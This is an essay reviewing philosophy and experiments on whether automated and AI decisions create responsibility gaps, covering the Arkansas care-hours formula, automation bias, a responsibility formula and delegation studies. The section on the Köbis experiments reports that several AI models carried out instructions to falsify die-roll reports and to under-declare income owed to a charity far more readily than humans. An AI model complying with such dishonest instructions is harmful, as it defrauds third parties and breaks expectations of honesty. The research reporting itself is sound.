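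Responsibility also depends on what the deployer knew. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, argues that there is no responsibility gap when officers knowingly deploy an autonomous weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they did not know that it could. But an agency that fails to check how its software works may be responsible for not knowing. In Arkansas, nobody noticed that the software took no account of diabetes.

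Deployers can also know how often a system will be wrong without knowing when. Matthias thought such statistics didn't help, because they cannot guarantee that a machine will get any particular case right. That is true, but somebody decided to accept the known error rate, as with the tumour-detecting program that Cooper and colleagues describe. This leaves a much smaller gap than the one Matthias described, in that there may be nobody to blame for the program missing one particular tumour.

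### Answering for harm without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks that AI, if anything, creates too much responsibility. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to an answer, even if all he can tell them is that he did his best. In Kiener's view, people who caused or helped to cause a harm must answer for it if they had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong.

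Kiener imagines a crash involving a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both people must answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others also contribute. The same goes for the testers, regulators and managers who contributed.

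This describes Arkansas better than a gap does, since the officials, the vendor, the designer and perhaps even the assessor all had something to explain. But victims cannot realistically question everyone, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer by declaring that they will answer for a system, which gives others permission to hold them to it. An agency could do this before it starts using a system by naming an official who will explain and correct the system's decisions.

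The philosopher Trystan Goetze reaches a similar position on the Blog of the APA by comparing developers and deployers to parents. Parents cannot fully control or predict what their children do, but other people still expect them to apologise for the damage and help put it right. Goetze thinks developers and deployers should do the same for damage their systems cause, and should replace a system if they cannot explain its decisions.

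Neither view fully answers Matthias, who wanted to know whom it is fair to blame. Kiener leaves the question of blame open until the answers show that somebody was at fault. But blame may matter less to an affected person than getting an explanation and a remedy. Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's principle that people who fail to do what they had reason to do should do the next best thing. By that principle, Arkansas should have explained the cut to Dobbs and also made up for any hours she lost by mistake.

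### Is the gap an excuse?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the idea that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to humans. If we cannot, and the machine is not the kind of thing anyone can sensibly blame, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so there is still no gap. A book chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

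The second half of Tigard's argument is less convincing than the first. Kiener points out that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent, so nobody sees one in the movements of the planets. A decision to cut someone's care is different, because people set up a system to make it. Tigard's case is therefore strongest where the harm can be traced to humans, as it usually can when an organisation chooses to automate its decisions about people.

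Other critics think talk of responsibility gaps helps the people who should be held responsible. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Jan Wasserziehr argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Williamson similarly complains that arguments about flawed technology let the companies behind it "hide in plain sight". A deployer that claims a gap to obscure its own choices is laundering its agency. These criticisms justify checking each supposed gap, but they don't prove that none exists, because a convenient excuse can also be true.

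### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks that some are worth having. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the distress. Handing it to another person only moves the distress to them, as Facebook did when it hired moderators to look at traumatic material. Handing it to a machine avoids this because a machine feels no distress, but the doctor is relieved only if nobody then traces the responsibility back to her.

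Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such choices to them. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. He also admits that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

On this view, feeling less answerable can be a benefit of automation. But officials can describe almost any decision about scarce money as tragic. Arkansas could have said that every way of dividing care hours leaves somebody short, even though it had chosen the hours and removed the nurses' discretion. Automation also relieves the decision-maker, while the affected person gets compensation at best.

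### Formulas, learned models and AI agents

Matthias did not think all software creates a responsibility gap. With a conventional program, he wrote, "Errors are always errors of the programmer", because people can inspect and correct the code. The Arkansas formula was this kind of program, which is why its inventor could spot a mistake during the trial. Recipients had trouble seeing who was responsible for the cuts, but the responsibility was not lost.

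A learned model, such as a neural network trained on past cases, contains no list of rules to read, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. But they can do this before anyone uses it, and the deployer can stop it from changing afterwards. Officials who have done the tests know roughly how often the model is wrong, and they are responsible for deciding that this error rate is acceptable. They may be unable to say why it refused a particular applicant, but they also chose to use a model that does not provide reasons. At most, responsibility is lost for individual mistakes that no reasonable test would have revealed.

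AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps without supervision, fit Matthias's argument best. He noted that an agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later. An agent that handles benefit claims might misread a record and stop a payment in a way that nobody foresaw. But somebody gave the agent the power to stop payments and could have required human approval each time. A real responsibility gap would exist only if nobody had reason to expect that type of harm. This becomes harder to claim as people learn how agents go wrong, because anyone who deploys one afterwards is taking a known risk.

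Matthias's premise that society cannot do without learning machines is also weaker for decisions about people. He had in mind tasks such as exploring planets, or diagnosing cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Arkansas, by contrast, already had nurses who could set care hours. An agency that could have kept control but gave it up can't easily be excused for lacking it.

### "A computer can never be held accountable"

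A slide that IBM reportedly used in internal training in 1979 states that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Simon Willison (2025) collected what people know about the slide's origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A Twitter user apparently first shared the picture in February 2017, a flood destroyed the original in 2019, and IBM's archivist could not find a copy. The slide is therefore poor evidence of IBM's policy, but it has become a popular argument against letting AI make decisions.

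The conclusion follows only with the added assumption that nobody will answer for a computer's decision, but a manager could. Goetze defends the slide's warning with the example of a student who applies for a loan. The student has no credit history but may qualify for a special offer, and can mention this to a human adviser, ask for reasons or complain to a supervisor. A program may have no field for student status, and there is no point in blaming it.

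Andy Masley, by contrast, argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that punishment is only a clumsy way to get people to behave better, and that there are more effective ways to correct computers. A company can record everything a self-driving car does and reprogram it after an accident. Nobody could do that to a human driver, and it would be monstrous to try. When a Waymo car ran over a cat in San Francisco, people could easily see which company to complain to, whereas human drivers who hit animals often drive away.

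Williamson makes a related point. A person whose rule is to take an umbrella when the chance of rain reaches 30% can check how well the rule works and change it, while someone who decides by instinct each morning has nothing to evaluate. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors applied similar reasoning to discrimination in 2018. As Danaher reports their argument, human decision-makers trade one kind of fairness against another in their heads, where the compromise usually goes unquestioned. To automate the decision, somebody has to make the compromise precise, and other people can then object to it.

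Danaher replies that designers can also build systems that keep the compromise obscure, and that for tragic choices this might even be preferable. So automation makes decisions easier to inspect only if designers allow it and somebody looks. In Arkansas, the diabetes omission became known only through a lawsuit.

The two sides also disagree about who should be able to demand an account. Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites research that found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. Software can create the same imbalance. It may give managers far more control over decisions than they had over their staff, as Masley argues, while an applicant who wants to object finds nobody to talk to, as Goetze argues.

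### Being owed a human decision

All these arguments concern machines that do harm or make mistakes. Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that handing over a decision can degrade people even when the machine is right. Her argument covers high-stakes decisions by people with special duties to those affected, such as doctors and judges. In her view, everyone is owed a basic respect as a human being. When a decision will change someone's life, that respect requires a human decision-maker who understands what is at stake for that person and makes the judgement their own. Neither an AI system nor an official who merely reports its output can do this.

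If Susienka is right, decision-makers feeling less answerable is a loss in itself, even if they treat people exactly as before. She writes that making such a decision "ought not leave us cold". Danaher would spare the doctor with two patients that burden, while Susienka thinks the patients are entitled to have someone bear it.

The argument is harder to apply when the machine makes better decisions. Suppose doctors wrongly refuse a life-saving treatment to ten patients in a thousand, and a machine wrongly refuses it to five. Few people would say that a doctor's attention was worth five extra deaths. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who has suffered from biased human decisions might prefer it. Her argument therefore shows that something is lost, but not that the loss always outweighs better results.

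Human decisions do not guarantee this respect either, since a hurried judge can pass sentence without much thought for the defendant. As a compromise, the machine could make a recommendation, and a doctor or judge could consider it, take responsibility for it and explain it to the person affected. Susienka doubts this would be enough. She expects people will seldom overrule the machine, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for systems they only partly control. Whether the compromise can work depends on how people respond to a machine's advice.

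## Experiments on people who take advice from machines or delegate to them

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people defer to machines. More recently, economists have tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Experiments can provide the comparison that was missing in Arkansas, because researchers can randomly assign some people to use a machine and others to decide without it.

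### Do people follow machines too readily?

In one of the best-known experiments, in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a monitoring task in a simulated cockpit. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had none. The students without the aid did better. Those with it missed problems that it failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

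In a second experiment by the same team, published in 2000, students who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also reports that social accountability reduces automation bias, and describes this as important for experts in the public eye, such as elected judges. According to the claim about the location of liability, deference leads to a loss of responsibility. These results suggest that a loss of responsibility also leads to deference, so people may defer more when their agency holds nobody to account for a decision.

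The cockpit experiments support the first step of the claim, that people defer to machines. Other researchers have found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms people. Hüholt and Szech (2026) report in their review, *Trusting machines with morality*, that this reluctance is especially strong in moral decisions. In studies by Bigman and Gray (2018), people objected to machines making medical, legal, military and driving decisions, even when the results were good. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that feeling morally obliged to follow one's own decision may contribute to the aversion.

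In many of these studies, people gave opinions about imaginary cases, and such opinions are a poor guide to how an official will use a machine's score. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, whether people trust a machine too much or too little depends on the type of task and how much of it the machine does. Complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and caseworkers often face both.

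Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human advisers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not do this, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had just made officials more careful.

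Research on dishonest advice supports the same conclusion. Leib and colleagues (2024) gave people advice that encouraged them to lie for money, and dishonesty rose by about 15% compared with no advice. Knowing whether the advice came from AI or a human made no difference. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main results.

These findings are compatible with the cockpit experiments, which compared people advised by a machine with people who had no adviser. People may give too much weight to advice in general, including a machine's. If so, replacing a human expert with software would not make officials more deferential, but introducing software might make them more deferential if they used to decide alone, as the Arkansas nurses did.

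### A formula for the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to calculate causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to an outcome. How often people follow a machine does not by itself show how much they contribute.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an outcome X has several possible values, each with probability p(x), its entropy is:

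H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Douer and Meyer define the human share of a final action Z as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

The slash inside the brackets means "given". The Ys stand for what the machine does: the information it collects (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The top of the fraction is therefore the uncertainty that remains about the action once everything the machine did is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human. For a machine that only puts cases into two groups, Y, and a human who then makes the decision, X, the formula becomes:

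Resp(X) = H(X/Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

Suppose software recommends approving 50 of 100 benefit claims and refusing the other 50. An official follows the recommendation 90 times and overrules it five times in each direction, so she also approves 50 and refuses 50. Both H(X) and H(Y) are one bit. The four combinations of recommendation and decision have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which gives H(X,Y) = 1.469 bits. The official's share is (1.469 − 1) ÷ 1, or about 47%. Her share would be about 8% if she overruled one recommendation in a hundred, again equally in both directions, and zero if she overruled none.

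Someone who agrees with the software nine times out of ten gets nearly half the responsibility, because the formula measures how poorly the recommendations predict her decisions, and even a few exceptions make those decisions much harder to predict. The formula doesn't account for her reasons, so an official who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of what it recommended would score zero. Douer and Meyer avoid such cases in their main example by assuming that the human is rational and knows how accurate the machine is.

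The result is also an average over many decisions, so it does not show who was responsible for a particular one. Douer and Meyer discuss another formula that does, by giving each person a responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made that person's choice decisive. If a panel of five votes unanimously to refuse a claim, two of the others would have to switch before any one member's vote decided the outcome, so each member's responsibility is one third. Douer and Meyer rejected this formula for their purpose because designers need to know in advance how much a person will contribute.

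A more serious limitation for locating liability is that the ResQu formula includes only the user and the machine. It counts the influence of officials who choose the software and set its rules as the machine's. An Arkansas nurse who could not change a recipient's tier would score zero for the decision, which seems fair, but the formula would assign 100% to the software and none to the department.

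Even so, the formula is useful for checking promises of human oversight. Douer and Meyer applied it to a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They found that the operator's share is often low, because a rational operator with a highly accurate system should nearly always agree with it. They therefore consider policies of keeping "humans in the loop" misleading, and warn that the law may hold someone fully responsible for an outcome they contributed very little to.

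### Do people know how much they contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared three versions of the human share of responsibility. The theoretical share is what the formula predicts for someone who makes the best possible use of the system. The measured share comes from applying the formula to what people actually did. The subjective share is people's estimate of their contribution.

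Sixty students played a factory inspector who had to accept or reject items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer. The lengths of good and defective items overlapped a lot for half of the students and less for the others, which made the first group less accurate. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict on each item. Each student did 100 trials with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. They gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

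| Student | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Student's own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students deferred more to the better system, but less than they should have. With that system, the less accurate students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. They overestimated their own ability and took almost four times the share the formula recommended. This is the opposite of automation bias, though the task was simple and the students saw after every trial whether they had been right.

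In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder rectangles used two versions of the better system. One was set to miss as few defects as possible, so it caught 99.6% of them but also flagged 65% of the good items. The students' measured share was 85% with this version and 43% with the balanced one. They relied less on the version set to priorities different from their own, even though it distinguished good items from defective ones equally well. Caseworkers might likewise rely less on software that refuses too many claims, if the agency lets them.

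The students judged their own share quite well. Across the six combinations in the two experiments, their average ratings rose and fell with the measured share (correlation 0.94). But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had relied on it. An impressive machine might therefore make people feel they contribute less than they do.

The ratings cover only part of felt responsibility. Students rated whether they had used the system's verdicts, had relied on them more than on their own eyes, and could have done as well without them. No question covered whether they felt they had to answer for a mistake. The closest was whether "a human remains responsible" when using the system. Agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the less accurate system and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the more accurate one, still above the middle of the scale. The students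 were also sorting rectangles, a task that affected no one they could feel responsible towards.

The experiments therefore support half of the third step, that people feel a decision is less their own doing when a good machine helps them. In this case the feeling was mostly correct. The experiments do not show whether it would also make people feel less answerable to someone they had harmed.

### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

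Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version of the dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide money with a recipient who has no say, so a selfish choice harms someone, if only slightly. Either two people or a person and a computer made the decision together. Hüholt and Szech report that sharing the decision with a machine made people more selfish, much as sharing it with another person did. People's sense of responsibility did not differ significantly between the human pairs and the mixed ones.

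The experiment bears on whether people will treat software as a colleague who shares the blame, which Bandura's work left open. If the computer had seemed like a tool, people paired with it should have felt more responsible than people paired with a human. The experiment found no such difference, though this does not prove that there is none. The result also suggests that sharing a decision with a machine does not weaken responsibility more than sharing it with a person. An agency that replaces one member of a two-person panel with software might see little change, but one that adds software to a decision that a single official used to make might see more selfish or careless choices.

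People may also use machines as an excuse to do nothing. Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that people did not correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. Dong and Bocian (2024) asked people to judge harmful decisions that a human and an AI had made together. People gave the AI more responsibility when they were the human in the story than when someone else was. This is one of the few direct tests of the second step, in which responsibility comes to seem the machine's, and it suggests that the shift is partly self-serving. Douer and Meyer's students, by contrast, rated other people's responsibility much as they rated their own, but they had done nothing wrong and needed no excuse.

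### Giving a moral choice to an AI

Hüholt and Szech ran experiments to test whether people would hand a moral decision over to an AI completely. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, and chance determined whether they were offered another participant or an AI as the delegate. Those who delegated never learned the result.

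Among 800 participants, mostly students, 17% delegated when offered an AI and 6.75% when offered a person. A larger experiment with representative samples from Germany and the United States found the same pattern, with 27.8% delegating to an AI and 18.3% to a person. This is surprising because many people object to machines making moral decisions. People may dislike the idea in general and still welcome the help when they have to choose. In the larger experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy.

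The larger experiment also measured responsibility on a five-point scale, with questions about how responsible participants felt, how responsible they liked to be, and how much moral obligation they felt. Participants who delegated gave ratings 0.76 points lower on average than those who decided for themselves, and the difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. This is some of the most direct evidence for the third step, but it does not show that delegating caused the lower ratings. Participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do so.

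Hüholt and Szech tried to avoid this problem by telling some participants that the decision was hypothetical. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when the decision is real. When the decision was real, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, but delegation to another person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%, which the researchers had not expected. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the decision was real, at 2.81 out of 5 against 2.63. Hüholt and Szech think that people talked themselves into trusting the AI so that they could pass on the responsibility. This is possible, but the difference is small, and an AI that was going to make a real decision may have seemed more capable than a hypothetical one.

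The reasons that participants gave in the smaller experiment are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said that it would make a better decision and 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4% said that the person would make a better decision and 44% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Because so many more people delegated to the AI, about 13 people wanted to pass responsibility to the AI and about 12 to another person, out of roughly 400 offered each. By their own account, people preferred the AI because they thought it would decide better, but they may not have known their real motives or may not have wanted to admit them.

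Neither donation hurt anybody, and participants had no money to gain from either. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on the fourth step, whether people treat others differently once a machine is involved. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* comes closer to testing this. Participants played a dictator game with $10 and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer to the recipient, although this took much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave significantly less than those who did not. The researchers think that using the AI made it morally easier to keep the money. But people who already planned to keep more may have been more likely to use ChatGPT.

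### Cheating through a machine

The largest set of experiments on conduct avoids much of this difficulty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants in total. Most used a standard test of honesty. Participants see ten rolls of a die, report each result and earn one US cent per spot reported, so they can earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

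In the first study, chance divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a simple program do it, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** participants specified which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Examples:** participants trained the program by choosing one of three sets of past reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or entirely sixes.
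- **Goals:** participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar:

| How participants reported | Honest participants, both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported for themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples | About 50% |
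| Set a goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they did not have to spell out the lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers compare this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and then looking the other way. They had not predicted that writing explicit rules would also reduce honesty, from 95% to 75%. A participant who tells a program to report every roll of one as a six knows exactly what it will do, so vagueness cannot explain the drop. Some people seem willing to cheat as long as something else makes the false report.

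The figures for examples and goals should be compared cautiously because honesty was easier to choose with some methods than others. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so if everyone had set it at random, 14% would have been "honest", compared with 33% for the three sets of examples. Köbis and colleagues' main findings held when they analysed the size of the false reports as well as whether people cheated. The order of the four methods is therefore probably right, but the drop to 15% may overstate how much worse people behave when they set a goal.

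The first study randomly assigned which participants had to delegate, so the difference cannot come from dishonest people choosing to use the machine. The study is therefore the best evidence so far for the fourth step, that people act differently when a machine carries out the decision. It does not show that they did so because they felt less responsible.

### Are machines worse than human helpers?

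To compare cheating through other people with cheating through machines, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI chatbot, each of which would report die rolls on their behalf. Some participants avoided asking outright for dishonest reports. One told the AI to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American.

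Participants said they had intended to ask for some dishonesty in about a quarter of their instructions. There was no evidence that they asked for more dishonesty from the AI than from the human. This fits Kirchkamp and Strobel's finding that a computer affects people much as a human partner does.

The human and AI agents, however, behaved very differently. The researchers gave the instructions to several AI models and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the people fully complied about 40% of the time and the models about 95%. Like Milgram's man at the switch, these models seldom refused, whereas a human assistant in real life might.

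Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 participants in the analysis intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

When participants in the tax game asked for nothing to be declared, the models obeyed 61% of the time and the human agents 26%. Both refused outright and declared everything 35% of the time. The humans more often compromised by declaring part of the income, which the models rarely did.

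The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers reduced the cheating most by adding a sentence to the user's instructions that forbade false reports of die rolls or income. General reminders about fairness worked less well. A deployer who wants honest results would therefore have to foresee the particular kind of cheating, and someone who hopes to benefit from the cheating has little reason to add the warning.

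Some caseworkers would quietly soften a harsh policy or refuse to carry it out. Replacing them with software may therefore lead to harsher results, even if the officials in charge feel just as responsible delegating to a machine as to a person.

### Is it the vagueness that makes people cheat?

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the Köbis experiments. The closest is a follow-up from the same Max Planck institute, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues point out that writing rules, choosing examples and turning a dial differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why people cheated. They therefore gave all 788 participants the same seven-point scale and changed only two things about it.

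The first change was to show half of the participants a table of what the program would report at each setting. The table did not make them more honest, as it should have if people cheat because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do. The average setting, where 7 meant the most cheating, was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw the table tried more settings and predicted their earnings more accurately, so they had evidently studied it.

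The other change was to the labels. For half of the participants, the ends of the scale read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". This lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The proportion choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the proportion choosing maximum cheating fell from 31% to 20%.

These results make it less likely that ignorance of the details allows people to cheat through a machine. Whether they have to see their choice as cheating seems to matter more. Many official systems also use neutral labels, such as a "tier" of care or a "risk score". If officials respond in the same way, explaining how a formula works would change their behaviour less than making them look at what it does to people. That is a large extrapolation from a dice game, though, and participants may have taken the word "cheating" as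 a hint about what the researchers wanted.

### Do people who feel less responsible behave worse?

The claim says that people treat others differently because they feel less answerable. Testing this requires measuring feelings and conduct in the same experiment, and few researchers have done so:

| Experiment | Do people defer? | Does responsibility seem the machine's? | Do they feel less responsible? | Do they act differently? |
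|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Tested | | | |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Tested | | | |
| Leib and colleagues | Tested | | | Tested |
| Douer and Meyer | Tested | | Partly tested | |
| Dong and Bocian | | Tested | | |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | | | Tested | Tested |
| Hüholt and Szech | | | Tested | |
| *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* | | Partly tested | | Tested |
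| Köbis and colleagues | | | Asked, no clear result | Tested |
| Engelmann and colleagues | | | Asked, guilt low throughout | Tested |

In studies that measured both people's feelings and their behaviour, the connection is weak. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility at the end of each study but could not clearly interpret the answers. In Engelmann's experiment, guilt was low in every group. The new labels changed what people did and made choosing a high setting seem less permissible, but they did not change guilt. People may have behaved better because they recognised the choice as wrong, without feeling guiltier.

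Feelings may still make a difference despite these weak results. Both teams asked their questions after the decision, and people who would have felt guilty about cheating could have avoided the guilt by being honest. That would leave mostly people who felt little guilt to report it. The stakes were also tiny. Reporting ten sixes earned 25 cents more than honest reports, at the expense of a research budget. The tax game took money from a charity instead, which fewer people may find easy to ignore.

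After trying all three methods, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and the tax experiments told Köbis and colleagues that they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. If people mainly wanted to escape responsibility, we would expect them to be keen to delegate again.

The experiments differ from real agencies most in who benefits. In the cheating experiments, the person who gave the instructions kept the money. A caseworker who passes on a cut in someone's care usually gains nothing from it, and may have professional training, answer to a supervisor and meet the affected person face to face. The caseworker has less reason to want an excuse than a participant in a dice game, but may need one much more, because the harm is greater and happens every day.

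## Studies of whom other people blame

The second step of the claim is that the machine comes to seem responsible for an automated decision. One test is to ask people who had no part in the decision whom they blame. Researchers usually measure this attributed responsibility with short invented stories in which either a human or a machine does something harmful.

Participants can blame as many parties as they like, so they can blame a machine without excusing the humans. The claim therefore needs evidence that the humans get less blame, and it matters whether those humans are deployers or operators.

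### Passing blame to a delegate

People can shift blame without a machine, by delegating a decision to another person. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one player divide money fairly, divide it unfairly or leave the choice to another player. The people who lost out could then punish either player. When the delegate chose the unfair division, they mainly punished the delegate, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. Studies of blame for automated decisions therefore need to compare a machine with a human delegate as well as with someone who decides alone.

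Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared delegating to a person with delegating to an algorithm in an experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Everyone solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and had to say in advance what they would do in each possible case.

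Participants who lost the bonus because of a wrong answer gave an average of €1.30 to someone who had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 to someone who had relied on their own work. When the delegate was a human, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine.

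The evidence for this is thin. The study tested the effect of delegating separately for machines and for humans and found it significant only for machines, which does not show that the two effects differ. The published figures imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Delegating to a human did not help at all, which is also surprising given what Bartling and Fischbacher found. The reason may be that the delegates in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment chose to be unfair, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle is only a mistake.

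Participants did not seem to expect any advantage from the machine. About 56% of those offered the machine delegated to it, and 46% of those offered a person did, but the difference was not significant. Participants who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, whether to the machine or to a person.

### Weaker outrage at a biased algorithm

The most extensive evidence for a shift comes from eight studies of sexism in hiring by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Their stories drew on a recruitment tool that Amazon built and then scrapped because it marked down women's applications. In most versions, a technology company hires almost no women because either an algorithm or a human resources specialist gives them low ratings. Participants answered these questions on scales from 0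 to 100:

| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discriminatory actions | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company, after learning of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Blame, anger and wish to punish the company | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

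Participants were less outraged at the algorithm because they thought it less prejudiced. When the researchers took this perception into account, the difference in outrage disappeared. In another study, they told some participants that the algorithm's programmers worked for a firm known for hostility to women. Those participants were as outraged as those who read about a human. People may therefore direct their outrage at a machine's makers if they know something damaging about them.

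In two of the studies, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference in outrage, and the researchers then recruited more, which makes a false positive more likely. But they announced the additions in advance and found the same pattern in five other studies, one with 1,503 people in Britain.

The ratings of the company matter more for the location of liability than the ratings of the algorithm, but they are much less consistent. Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm from the start. Once they learned of the discrimination, they were about as outraged at that company as at the one with a human recruiter. When other participants compared two such companies directly, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. In a study of Norwegian technology workers, the algorithm again caused less outrage, but participants were no less likely to want an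 apology, an internal audit and more effort to hire women.

The difference in legal liability is larger, but the wording of the question made such a difference likely. Participants, all men, read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who doubts that software can be prejudiced could rate the company less liable simply by applying that rule.

People may not see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. In a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite from four studies with 1,252 participants. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that when people thought an algorithm's decision was unfair or harmful, they blamed its designers and users more, but their judgment of the algorithm hardly changed. Making the algorithm explainable did not change how much they blamed anyone.

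### Judging oneself and judging others

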